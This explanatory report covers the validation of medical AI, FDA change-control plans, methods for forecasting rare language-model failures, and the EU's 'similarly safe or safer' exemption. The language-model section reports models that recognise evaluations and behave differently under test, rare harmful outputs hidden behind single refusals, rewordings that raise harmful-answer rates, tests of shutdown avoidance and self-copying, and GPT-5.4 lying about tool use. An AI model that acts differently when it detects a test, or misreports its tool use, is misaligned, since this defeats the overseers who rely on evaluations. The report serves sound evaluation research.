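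A model can also become less accurate without being changed. Researchers followed EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with no steady decline in its AUC, but a surgeon who relied on the percentage would have thought the operation almost three times as dangerous as it was. Statisticians call the match between predicted and actual percentages calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it more likely than ranking to fail in a new place or a later year.

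Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, arguing that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. They point out that many models use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order and when, as well as information about the patient's body. They therefore don't expect a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, and would be suspicious if it did.

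The two groups agree about local tests but differ on the value of studies elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues want more of these studies, in many places, to measure how much a model's performance varies. Their advice seems better for a small hospital. If a model has done well in 50 varied hospitals, the next one can reasonably expect a decent result and use its own few cases to look for signs of trouble. If the 50 results vary widely, the hospital knows that it can't rely on any of them.

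### What a local test involves, and who does it

The procedure that Youssef and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Run the model on the hospital's past records and compare its output with what happened to the patients.
2. Run it in silent mode, so that it scores current patients but staff don't see the scores.
3. Tune it on the data collected during the silent period.
4. Repeat the evaluation regularly while the model is in use.

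The stakes affect how much testing is necessary. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to where people will use the model and the consequences of a mistake, with no universal minimum. It still advises a silent trial after the tests on old records and before the model influences treatment.

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients from the smaller group, here those with sepsis. With 200 cases, a hospital can measure the share of them that the model catches to within about 7 percentage points, and with 100 cases to within about 10. Sepsis rates at the four health systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, so finding 200 cases takes between 2,800 and 9,100 visits.

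A large hospital can do this quickly. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it would have reached 200 in under three weeks. A small hospital with 300 visits a month and a sepsis rate of 2.2% would see fewer than seven cases a month. It would need about 15 months to find 100 and two and a half years to find 200, and its patients and routines might change in the meantime. Using past records avoids the wait, but a small hospital has to go back further to find enough cases, and older records reflect older ways of treating patients.

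Small hospitals can pool their results, as the six Emory hospitals did. But as with Waymo's figures, a good average can hide one hospital where the model does badly.

Many hospitals now do some local testing. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports survey results for hospitals that use machine learning:

| Activity | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
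| Checked for bias in all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated and monitored models after introduction | not given | 58.1% |

The hospitals supplied these answers themselves, and the answers don't show how many patients each check covered, so a check on 20 cases counts the same as one on 2,000. The survey also found that large hospitals were 15 percentage points more likely than small ones to have adopted machine learning, and that members of a health system were 27 points more likely than independent hospitals.

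About three in ten hospitals using machine learning therefore did not check the accuracy of most of their models even in 2024, and about four in ten did not monitor them afterwards. Patients at these hospitals are protected mainly by evidence gathered elsewhere. Singh concluded from the Michigan results that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight.

### Approving the developer: the FDA's pre-certification pilot

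A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually has to apply to the FDA first. In the most common procedure, called 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. (European rules for general-purpose AI models now contain a similar comparison.) A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest of the three.

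Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through its 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to an older product. More than a third of the older products that companies chose didn't use machine learning. Equivalence to conventional software may show that a device has the same purpose, but it is little evidence of how the learned part will behave.

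All these procedures judge one device at a time, and developers may have to apply again after a significant update. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot scheme called Pre-Cert to find out whether it could judge the developer instead. The plan had three stages:

- The FDA would appraise the company's culture, staff and procedures, including how it manages risk, tests software and controls changes.
- An approved company's devices would receive a shorter review before sale.
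- The company would monitor how its devices performed in use and share the results.

The agency enrolled nine companies. It couldn't easily take more, because collecting identical information from ten or more requires separate government clearance. Appraisal teams interviewed engineers, clinical staff and managers, and gathered 250 measures that companies use to track their own work, such as complaints, software defects, security problems and withdrawn releases.

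To test the idea, FDA staff replaced part of the usual software documents in earlier applications with a summary of the appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a statement that the company had passed or a full, detailed report, but a summary between the two left them with more questions than it answered. The FDA also planned to run the new procedure alongside real De Novo applications and compare the two decisions.

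The pilot ended in September 2022, after five years, and the FDA never adopted the scheme. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) gives mostly legal reasons. The agency could not require companies to provide more information than the law already demanded. It had also limited the trial to De Novo applications, so few devices were available, and each De Novo decision creates rules for every later device of the same kind, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. Only Congress could remove these obstacles. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) recounts that at least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority.

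The report also included a problem that a new law would not have solved. The FDA found that information about a company's procedures could count for several of its devices, but that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough.

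The Epic case helps explain why, since a company can track its complaints and defects carefully and still define sepsis in a way that doesn't suit a hospital in Michigan. That problem would probably not show up in the indicators until somebody compared the model's scores with actual patients. The pilot also covered too few devices to show whether companies with better appraisals make safer products, which was the assumption behind the scheme.

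The agency suggests that a future scheme could still use appraisals to shorten the review of each device, so that reviewers can concentrate on clinical results and security.

### Approving a list of future changes

The FDA has had more success with a narrower idea, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

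- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance with pass marks fixed beforehand, and the way users will receive the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

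Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also link each change to the tests that apply to it, because a general accuracy test might miss the harm a particular change could cause.

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, and that version applies in 2026. The guidance covers all three application procedures, including premarket approval. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling and quality systems and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application.

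### One plan in use: a lung-scan program

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Its authors include staff of IMVARIA, which developed Fibresolve.

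Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If any of these details is missing, the program uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to pass the tests that version 1 had passed, with a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the program identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the program correctly clears. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, which means it could not be worse by more than an agreed margin, in this case 10 percentage points. To meet this requirement, the whole plausible range for the difference had to lie above −10.

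The developer ran both versions on the same 300 patients from the original study. The patient counts in the next table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

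Version 2 passed. The data make a loss of 10 points very unlikely, but they don't show that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. Both versions found only about 12% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was close to normal, so the extra information did not help with early disease.

Reusing the patients saved a lot of time. About 95% of them had had surgery or a biopsy that provided tissue for the diagnosis, and in half of the cases more than 213 days passed between the first assessment and the final diagnosis. A new study would have had to recruit patients and then wait at least that long for many of the diagnoses.

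The reused data also limit the result. The cases came from two American centres and dated from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison can't show whether scanners or patients have changed since then. Testing more versions on the same 300 patients also gives the developer more chances to pass by luck, as with the certification sets for aircraft.

Because of the margin, a new version that missed five more of every 100 patients with the disease would have a fair chance of passing a test of this size. If each update only had to match the one before, several such losses could add up. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised prevents this. The fixed minimums of 30% and 80% also limit it, though more loosely.

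### Which changes still need a new application

A plan covers only the changes it describes, and only if the manufacturer makes them as described. A separate FDA draft deals with plans for all medical devices. According to a summary of it by the consultancy The FDA Group, changes that don't normally belong in a plan include new groups of patients, most changes that need new clinical data, and fixes made in response to a safety problem or recall. For devices that need premarket approval, Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan* says that minor software improvements can go into a plan but significant changes generally can't.

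Suppose the FDA had authorised the clinic's message sorter with a plan of this kind:

- The spelling update could go ahead without an application if the plan lists it and the new version passes every test. If it fails one, the developer can't release it under the plan.
- Accepting messages about children would normally need a new application, because it adds a group of patients.
- Replacing the underlying model with a supplier's newer one would need an application if the change is significant and the plan doesn't mention it.
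- A repair after the sorter had missed several strokes would probably need one too, even though the clinic would want it urgently.

Very small changes don't need an application in the first place, with or without a plan. The manufacturer only has to document them.

Few devices had plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 authorisations in 2024 (16.7%), and more than half of those 28 were in radiology. Almost all of these applications were submitted before the final guidance was published, so the share may have risen since.

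In the same study, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) application and 372 days for a De Novo one. Once a De Novo device is on the market, later versions can usually go through the 510(k) procedure, so 151 days is the better estimate of the time a plan saves on each update that would otherwise need an application. Reviewing four such updates one after another would take about 600 days, so a manufacturer could not release all four in a year. But the plan doesn't shorten the manufacturer's own testing, and preparing and reviewing the plan takes some time at the beginning. The medians also don't separate updates from entirely new products, so the net saving is uncertain.

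Change plans and local testing could be combined. A plan could list retraining on a hospital's own records as a permitted change and specify the test each retrained copy has to pass. The FDA would approve the test once, and every hospital would still run it on its own patients. The small hospital with seven sepsis cases a month would need just as long as before to collect enough cases for the test.

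A plan also takes effect only when the manufacturer changes the product. EuroSCORE's predictions became less accurate because surgery became safer and the patients changed, while the model stayed the same. To catch that kind of failure, someone has to keep comparing predictions with patient outcomes, which only 58.1% of the hospitals using machine learning reported doing in 2024.

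## Forecasting rare failures of language models from a short test

Monitoring a model after release, as some hospitals do, catches a failure only after it has happened. People send language models billions of prompts a day, so even a very rare failure will turn up soon after release. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast how often a model will fail in use by testing it on far fewer prompts.

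Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one answer per million. A tester who tries 3,000 prompts has a 99.7% chance of seeing no such answer, and by the 3/p rule this result supports only an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the chatbot gives a billion answers a day, about 1,000 of them will be dangerous, but the test result is also compatible with nearly a million.

### What a single refusal can hide

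Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 attempts at each question, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, a difference that could not be seen from the single-answer test.

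Even when the model refuses a prompt, the tester can learn something by estimating how likely the model was to fail. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

### How the forecast works

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

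1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger collection of prompts is likely to contain worse ones. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, describes how quickly the highest probability rises as the collection grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line at high scores. Their Gumbel-tail method, named after the distribution it assumes, fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

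A straight line means that the exponent of the original probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt produces the bad answer |
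|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000, and the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, a method they call log-normal. The next table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

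| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The bell curve does badly because ordinary prompts determine its shape, while the risk comes from extreme ones. It also underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

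The individual errors behind the 50-fold average varied widely. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the 50-fold average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3,000-fold. Most of these probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error from about 100-fold to 22-fold.

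Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating whole answers. But a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those that contained key information. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of them were right about whether its probability of producing that information would exceed one half.

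They also tested misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, the Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. That is a much smaller advantage. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

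### What the forecast takes for granted

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues drew both from one collection, so their results don't show what happens when the users change. The forecast also applies only to the model they measured, so an updated model would require new measurements.

The third assumption is that users don't adapt. A real attacker who gets a refusal will try other wording. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of rewording without any trickery by having another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times while keeping its meaning. For one question to Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. An attacker who searches for such wordings will find the extreme prompts much sooner than random sampling would.

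Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most about three orders of magnitude, and they expect that reaching billions of prompts would need only slightly more. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude from a line still fitted to ten points.

Later methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 200 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/200. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need by repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

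Their estimates from 30% of the reworded questions also predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the 70% closely resembled questions in the test.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's answers. They move towards a failure in stages, keeping the worst cases at each stage and generating similar prompts, then multiply the probabilities of the stages. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and they warn that their results do not estimate how often the failure occurs in real use. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether to release one.

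### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic prompts is to take them from users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those from the simulation.

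The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The next table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
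| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast of this behavior's rate was too low by a factor of 21, and the previous model's rate would have been a better guess.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts got it right in 7. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, Replay's forecasts scored no better than assuming that nothing would change. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but this is of limited help because nobody knows beforehand which categories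 will change that much.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. A faithful replay should have produced the same rates as real use, but in the worst categories it did not. The replay system differed from the real one, probably in how it generated replies. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues have since fixed the generation problem, so later forecasts may be better.

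Tools are harder to replay, because a coding agent may try to change files or contact services that no longer look the same. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitation was made without this extra material, the figure was only 11.6%.

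Outside evaluators seldom have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. An outsider could therefore get a rough estimate, at least for chat. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly, so forecasts based on it provide little information about those uses.

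Replay alone is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 replies and could rule out only kinds that occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below that rate would still cause nearly 30,000 incidents daily. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, which would make replay more like the methods of Jones and Angell.

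### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine frontier models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best of these models reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. As with the sepsis models, an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

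Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models and newer material, and found AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't measure whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues do, however, cite experiments in which suppressing the internal signs of test recognition changed how safely models behaved.

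Evaluators already treat models' ability to detect tests as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model's output so often identified the situation as a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found increased awareness of testing in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the publication Transformer.

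A longer test doesn't help here. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies to prompts it classifies as real, and never in replies to prompts it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test prompts, it will misbehave in about 1 of 100,000 test replies. A tester would probably see no failures in 30,000 prompts and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the model misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its true rate in use is about 1 in 1,050, almost ten times that limit. Extrapolating from the worst test prompts would produce the same error.

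Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. In this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations begun by an older model.

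That difference may matter, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affected how test-like it seemed to other models, and the effect remained after they regenerated the last nine messages. An older model's style therefore survives a replay, but it is not yet known whether a new model would take that style as a sign of a test. Developers are also trying to make invented scenarios more convincing, as in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its automated auditing tool.

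### Failures that develop over a conversation

A model can also pass a test because the test ends too soon. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic describes a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, according to Business Standard. Each of the user's questions may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. A test that grades one reply at a time can miss this.

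Anthropic also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, yet a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help. The paper recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and that the tested model fail if any of its replies is inappropriate.

Grading the whole conversation can change the result considerably. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk. If each reply in a 20-reply conversation independently had that chance of being appropriate, about a quarter of such conversations would contain a failure. Real replies are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the user keeps pushing. Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios,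 some of which build pressure over several turns, and found that even the best models were weak in particular categories.

Williams and colleagues, by contrast, saw no meaningful improvement in early trials when they simulated several further replies instead of one. The two findings are compatible. Williams and colleagues start their replays from real conversations, many already several turns long, and measure how often ordinary users encounter a problem, while Anthropic uses simulated users to find out what a persistent person could obtain.

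Both approaches usually rely on AI graders, which may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. To find rare failures, a grader also needs a very low rate of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million replies that contain one real failure, and people will have to read all the flagged replies.

### When a short test is enough

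A short test can replace a long one when the prompts come from the traffic the model will receive, the model cannot easily tell that it is being tested, and a grader can reliably recognise the failure. The forecast then needs a margin at least as large as its past errors. OpenAI's largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, so a developer who needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need a forecast of about 1 in 200,000. Developers have no record from which to set the margin for failures so rare that nobody has been able to compare forecasts with outcomes. A forecast based on ordinary users also does not show what failures a determined attacker can find.

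The spelling update to the clinic's message sorter is a favourable case because each message gets one answer and the messages are real. The clinic could run last month's messages through both versions, and doctors would only need to check those on which the versions disagree to see whether the update had made things worse. The clinic has no parents' messages to replay, so it would have to collect them first, perhaps by running the sorter in silent mode.

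## The European Union's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer that has tested one model thoroughly may argue that a smaller, related model needs less testing. The European Union has written conditions for accepting that argument for the most advanced general-purpose models. They resemble the FDA's 510(k) procedure, except that the developer itself judges the comparison with the older model and doesn't need a regulator's approval before release.

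### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from what those models can do. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule for similar models.

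The chairs of that chapter drafted it for only 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. Outside evaluators could hardly study them all in depth, which is a practical reason to exempt models that closely resemble an earlier one.

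The Act's obligations for new models began in August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them. The Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

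### The two tests

The rule is in an appendix to the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies to one risk at a time, so a model may count as safe for comparison on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. Every developer has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

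The developer begins by choosing a "safe reference model". A model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, inclinations and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights.
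- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three things are true:

- After looking for ways in which the new model could cause harm, the developer doesn't foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
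- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference, but the Code doesn't give a figure for the margin.

Copies of the Code word these conditions differently. The PDF copy of the chapter requires "relevant" benchmarks without specifying what they measure. The Future of Life Institute's copy and the one that Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of the chapter, published in *Code of Practice* both require benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. Only the PDF copy lists design and affordances, such as access to tools, among the differences to consider. Zacherl tells readers to rely on the Commission's own PDF wherever his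 copy differs from it.

For these comparisons, "model" means a single version. If the developer later gives the new model a web browser, the version with the browser needs its own comparison.

### What the developer no longer has to do

| Duty | Without the exemption | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent evaluators before release | Applies to each systemic risk, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | No duty for the risk in question |
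| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Applies | No duty for the risk in question |
| Updating the risk report every six months | Applies to the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No duty if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified |
| Publishing a summary of the risk report | Applies where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | No duty |

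Before releasing a similarly safe or safer model, the developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, add safeguards where necessary and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to send the AI Office a report justifying its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similar.

If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another that does. Otherwise, the developer must complete everything the exemption let it skip, including the outside evaluation.

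### A large model and two siblings

Suppose a developer releases a model called Large after a full assessment that included outside evaluators. The developer then trains two smaller versions, Medium and Small, and gives Medium extra training on computer security. The benchmark scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 82 | 75 | 61 |
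| Biology | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| Hacking | 55 | 63 | 31 |
| How users get it | Developer's own service | Developer's own service | Download |

Medium scores well below Large in biology, so it can have the exemption for biological weapons if nothing else about it raises the risk. It can't have the exemption for cyberattacks, because it is better than Large at hacking. The developer would need outside evaluators to test Medium only for cyberattacks. The developer would also have to update Medium's report every six months if Medium is among its most capable models.

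Medium's 8-point lead in hacking could be due to chance, but this doubt counts against the exemption because the Code requires a margin for measurement errors. If the benchmark has 200 questions and the two models' errors are unrelated, chance alone can shift the difference by nearly 10 points in either direction. Narrowing that uncertainty to 1 point would take about 18,000 questions, too many for a light-weight benchmark. A short benchmark is therefore most useful when the sibling is clearly weaker than the reference.

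Small is weaker than Large at everything, but anyone can download it, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where the developer can't see. Large's users can't do this. Making Small downloadable could create a new scenario for harm and removes safeguards that protected Large, so Small could fail to qualify for the exemption despite its low scores. The developer could still argue that a model this weak would give an attacker little help even without safeguards. The case for the exemption would be much simpler if the developer offered Small only through its own service, with the same filters as Large.

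Suppose that some months later, researchers find that Large gives real help in making a pathogen. The developer can then no longer treat Large as a safe reference for biological weapons, so Medium loses its basis for comparison. The developer could look for an older model that scores at least as high as Medium in biology, or arrange the outside evaluation that Medium never had. Medium can stay on the market during the six months if its own risk remains acceptable. But the developer can't simply wait, because a serious incident or near miss with a similar model can itself be a reason to update Medium's report, and the Code counts a reference and its siblings as similar models.

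### Older models as references

A model that reached the market on 9 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, but one that arrived on 11 July must complete it first. The chairs' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market at the time, so all three meet the condition on dates. Because of the Act's transition period, such a model can serve as a reference for a new one before having to meet the rules itself.

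This is partly reasonable, because people have now used these models for well over a year, often with fewer safeguards than later models have, and that experience is evidence about their risks. But the condition only requires that the developer have no reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. As with side effects in a drug trial, an absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety unless somebody looked for harm. Much misuse would also happen where the developer could not see it.

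The benchmark condition limits the harm the exemption can do. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the older models can't serve as references for them. The older models can only help smaller or weaker models qualify for the exemption, and they will become less useful as references as even small models overtake them.

### Capability and inclination

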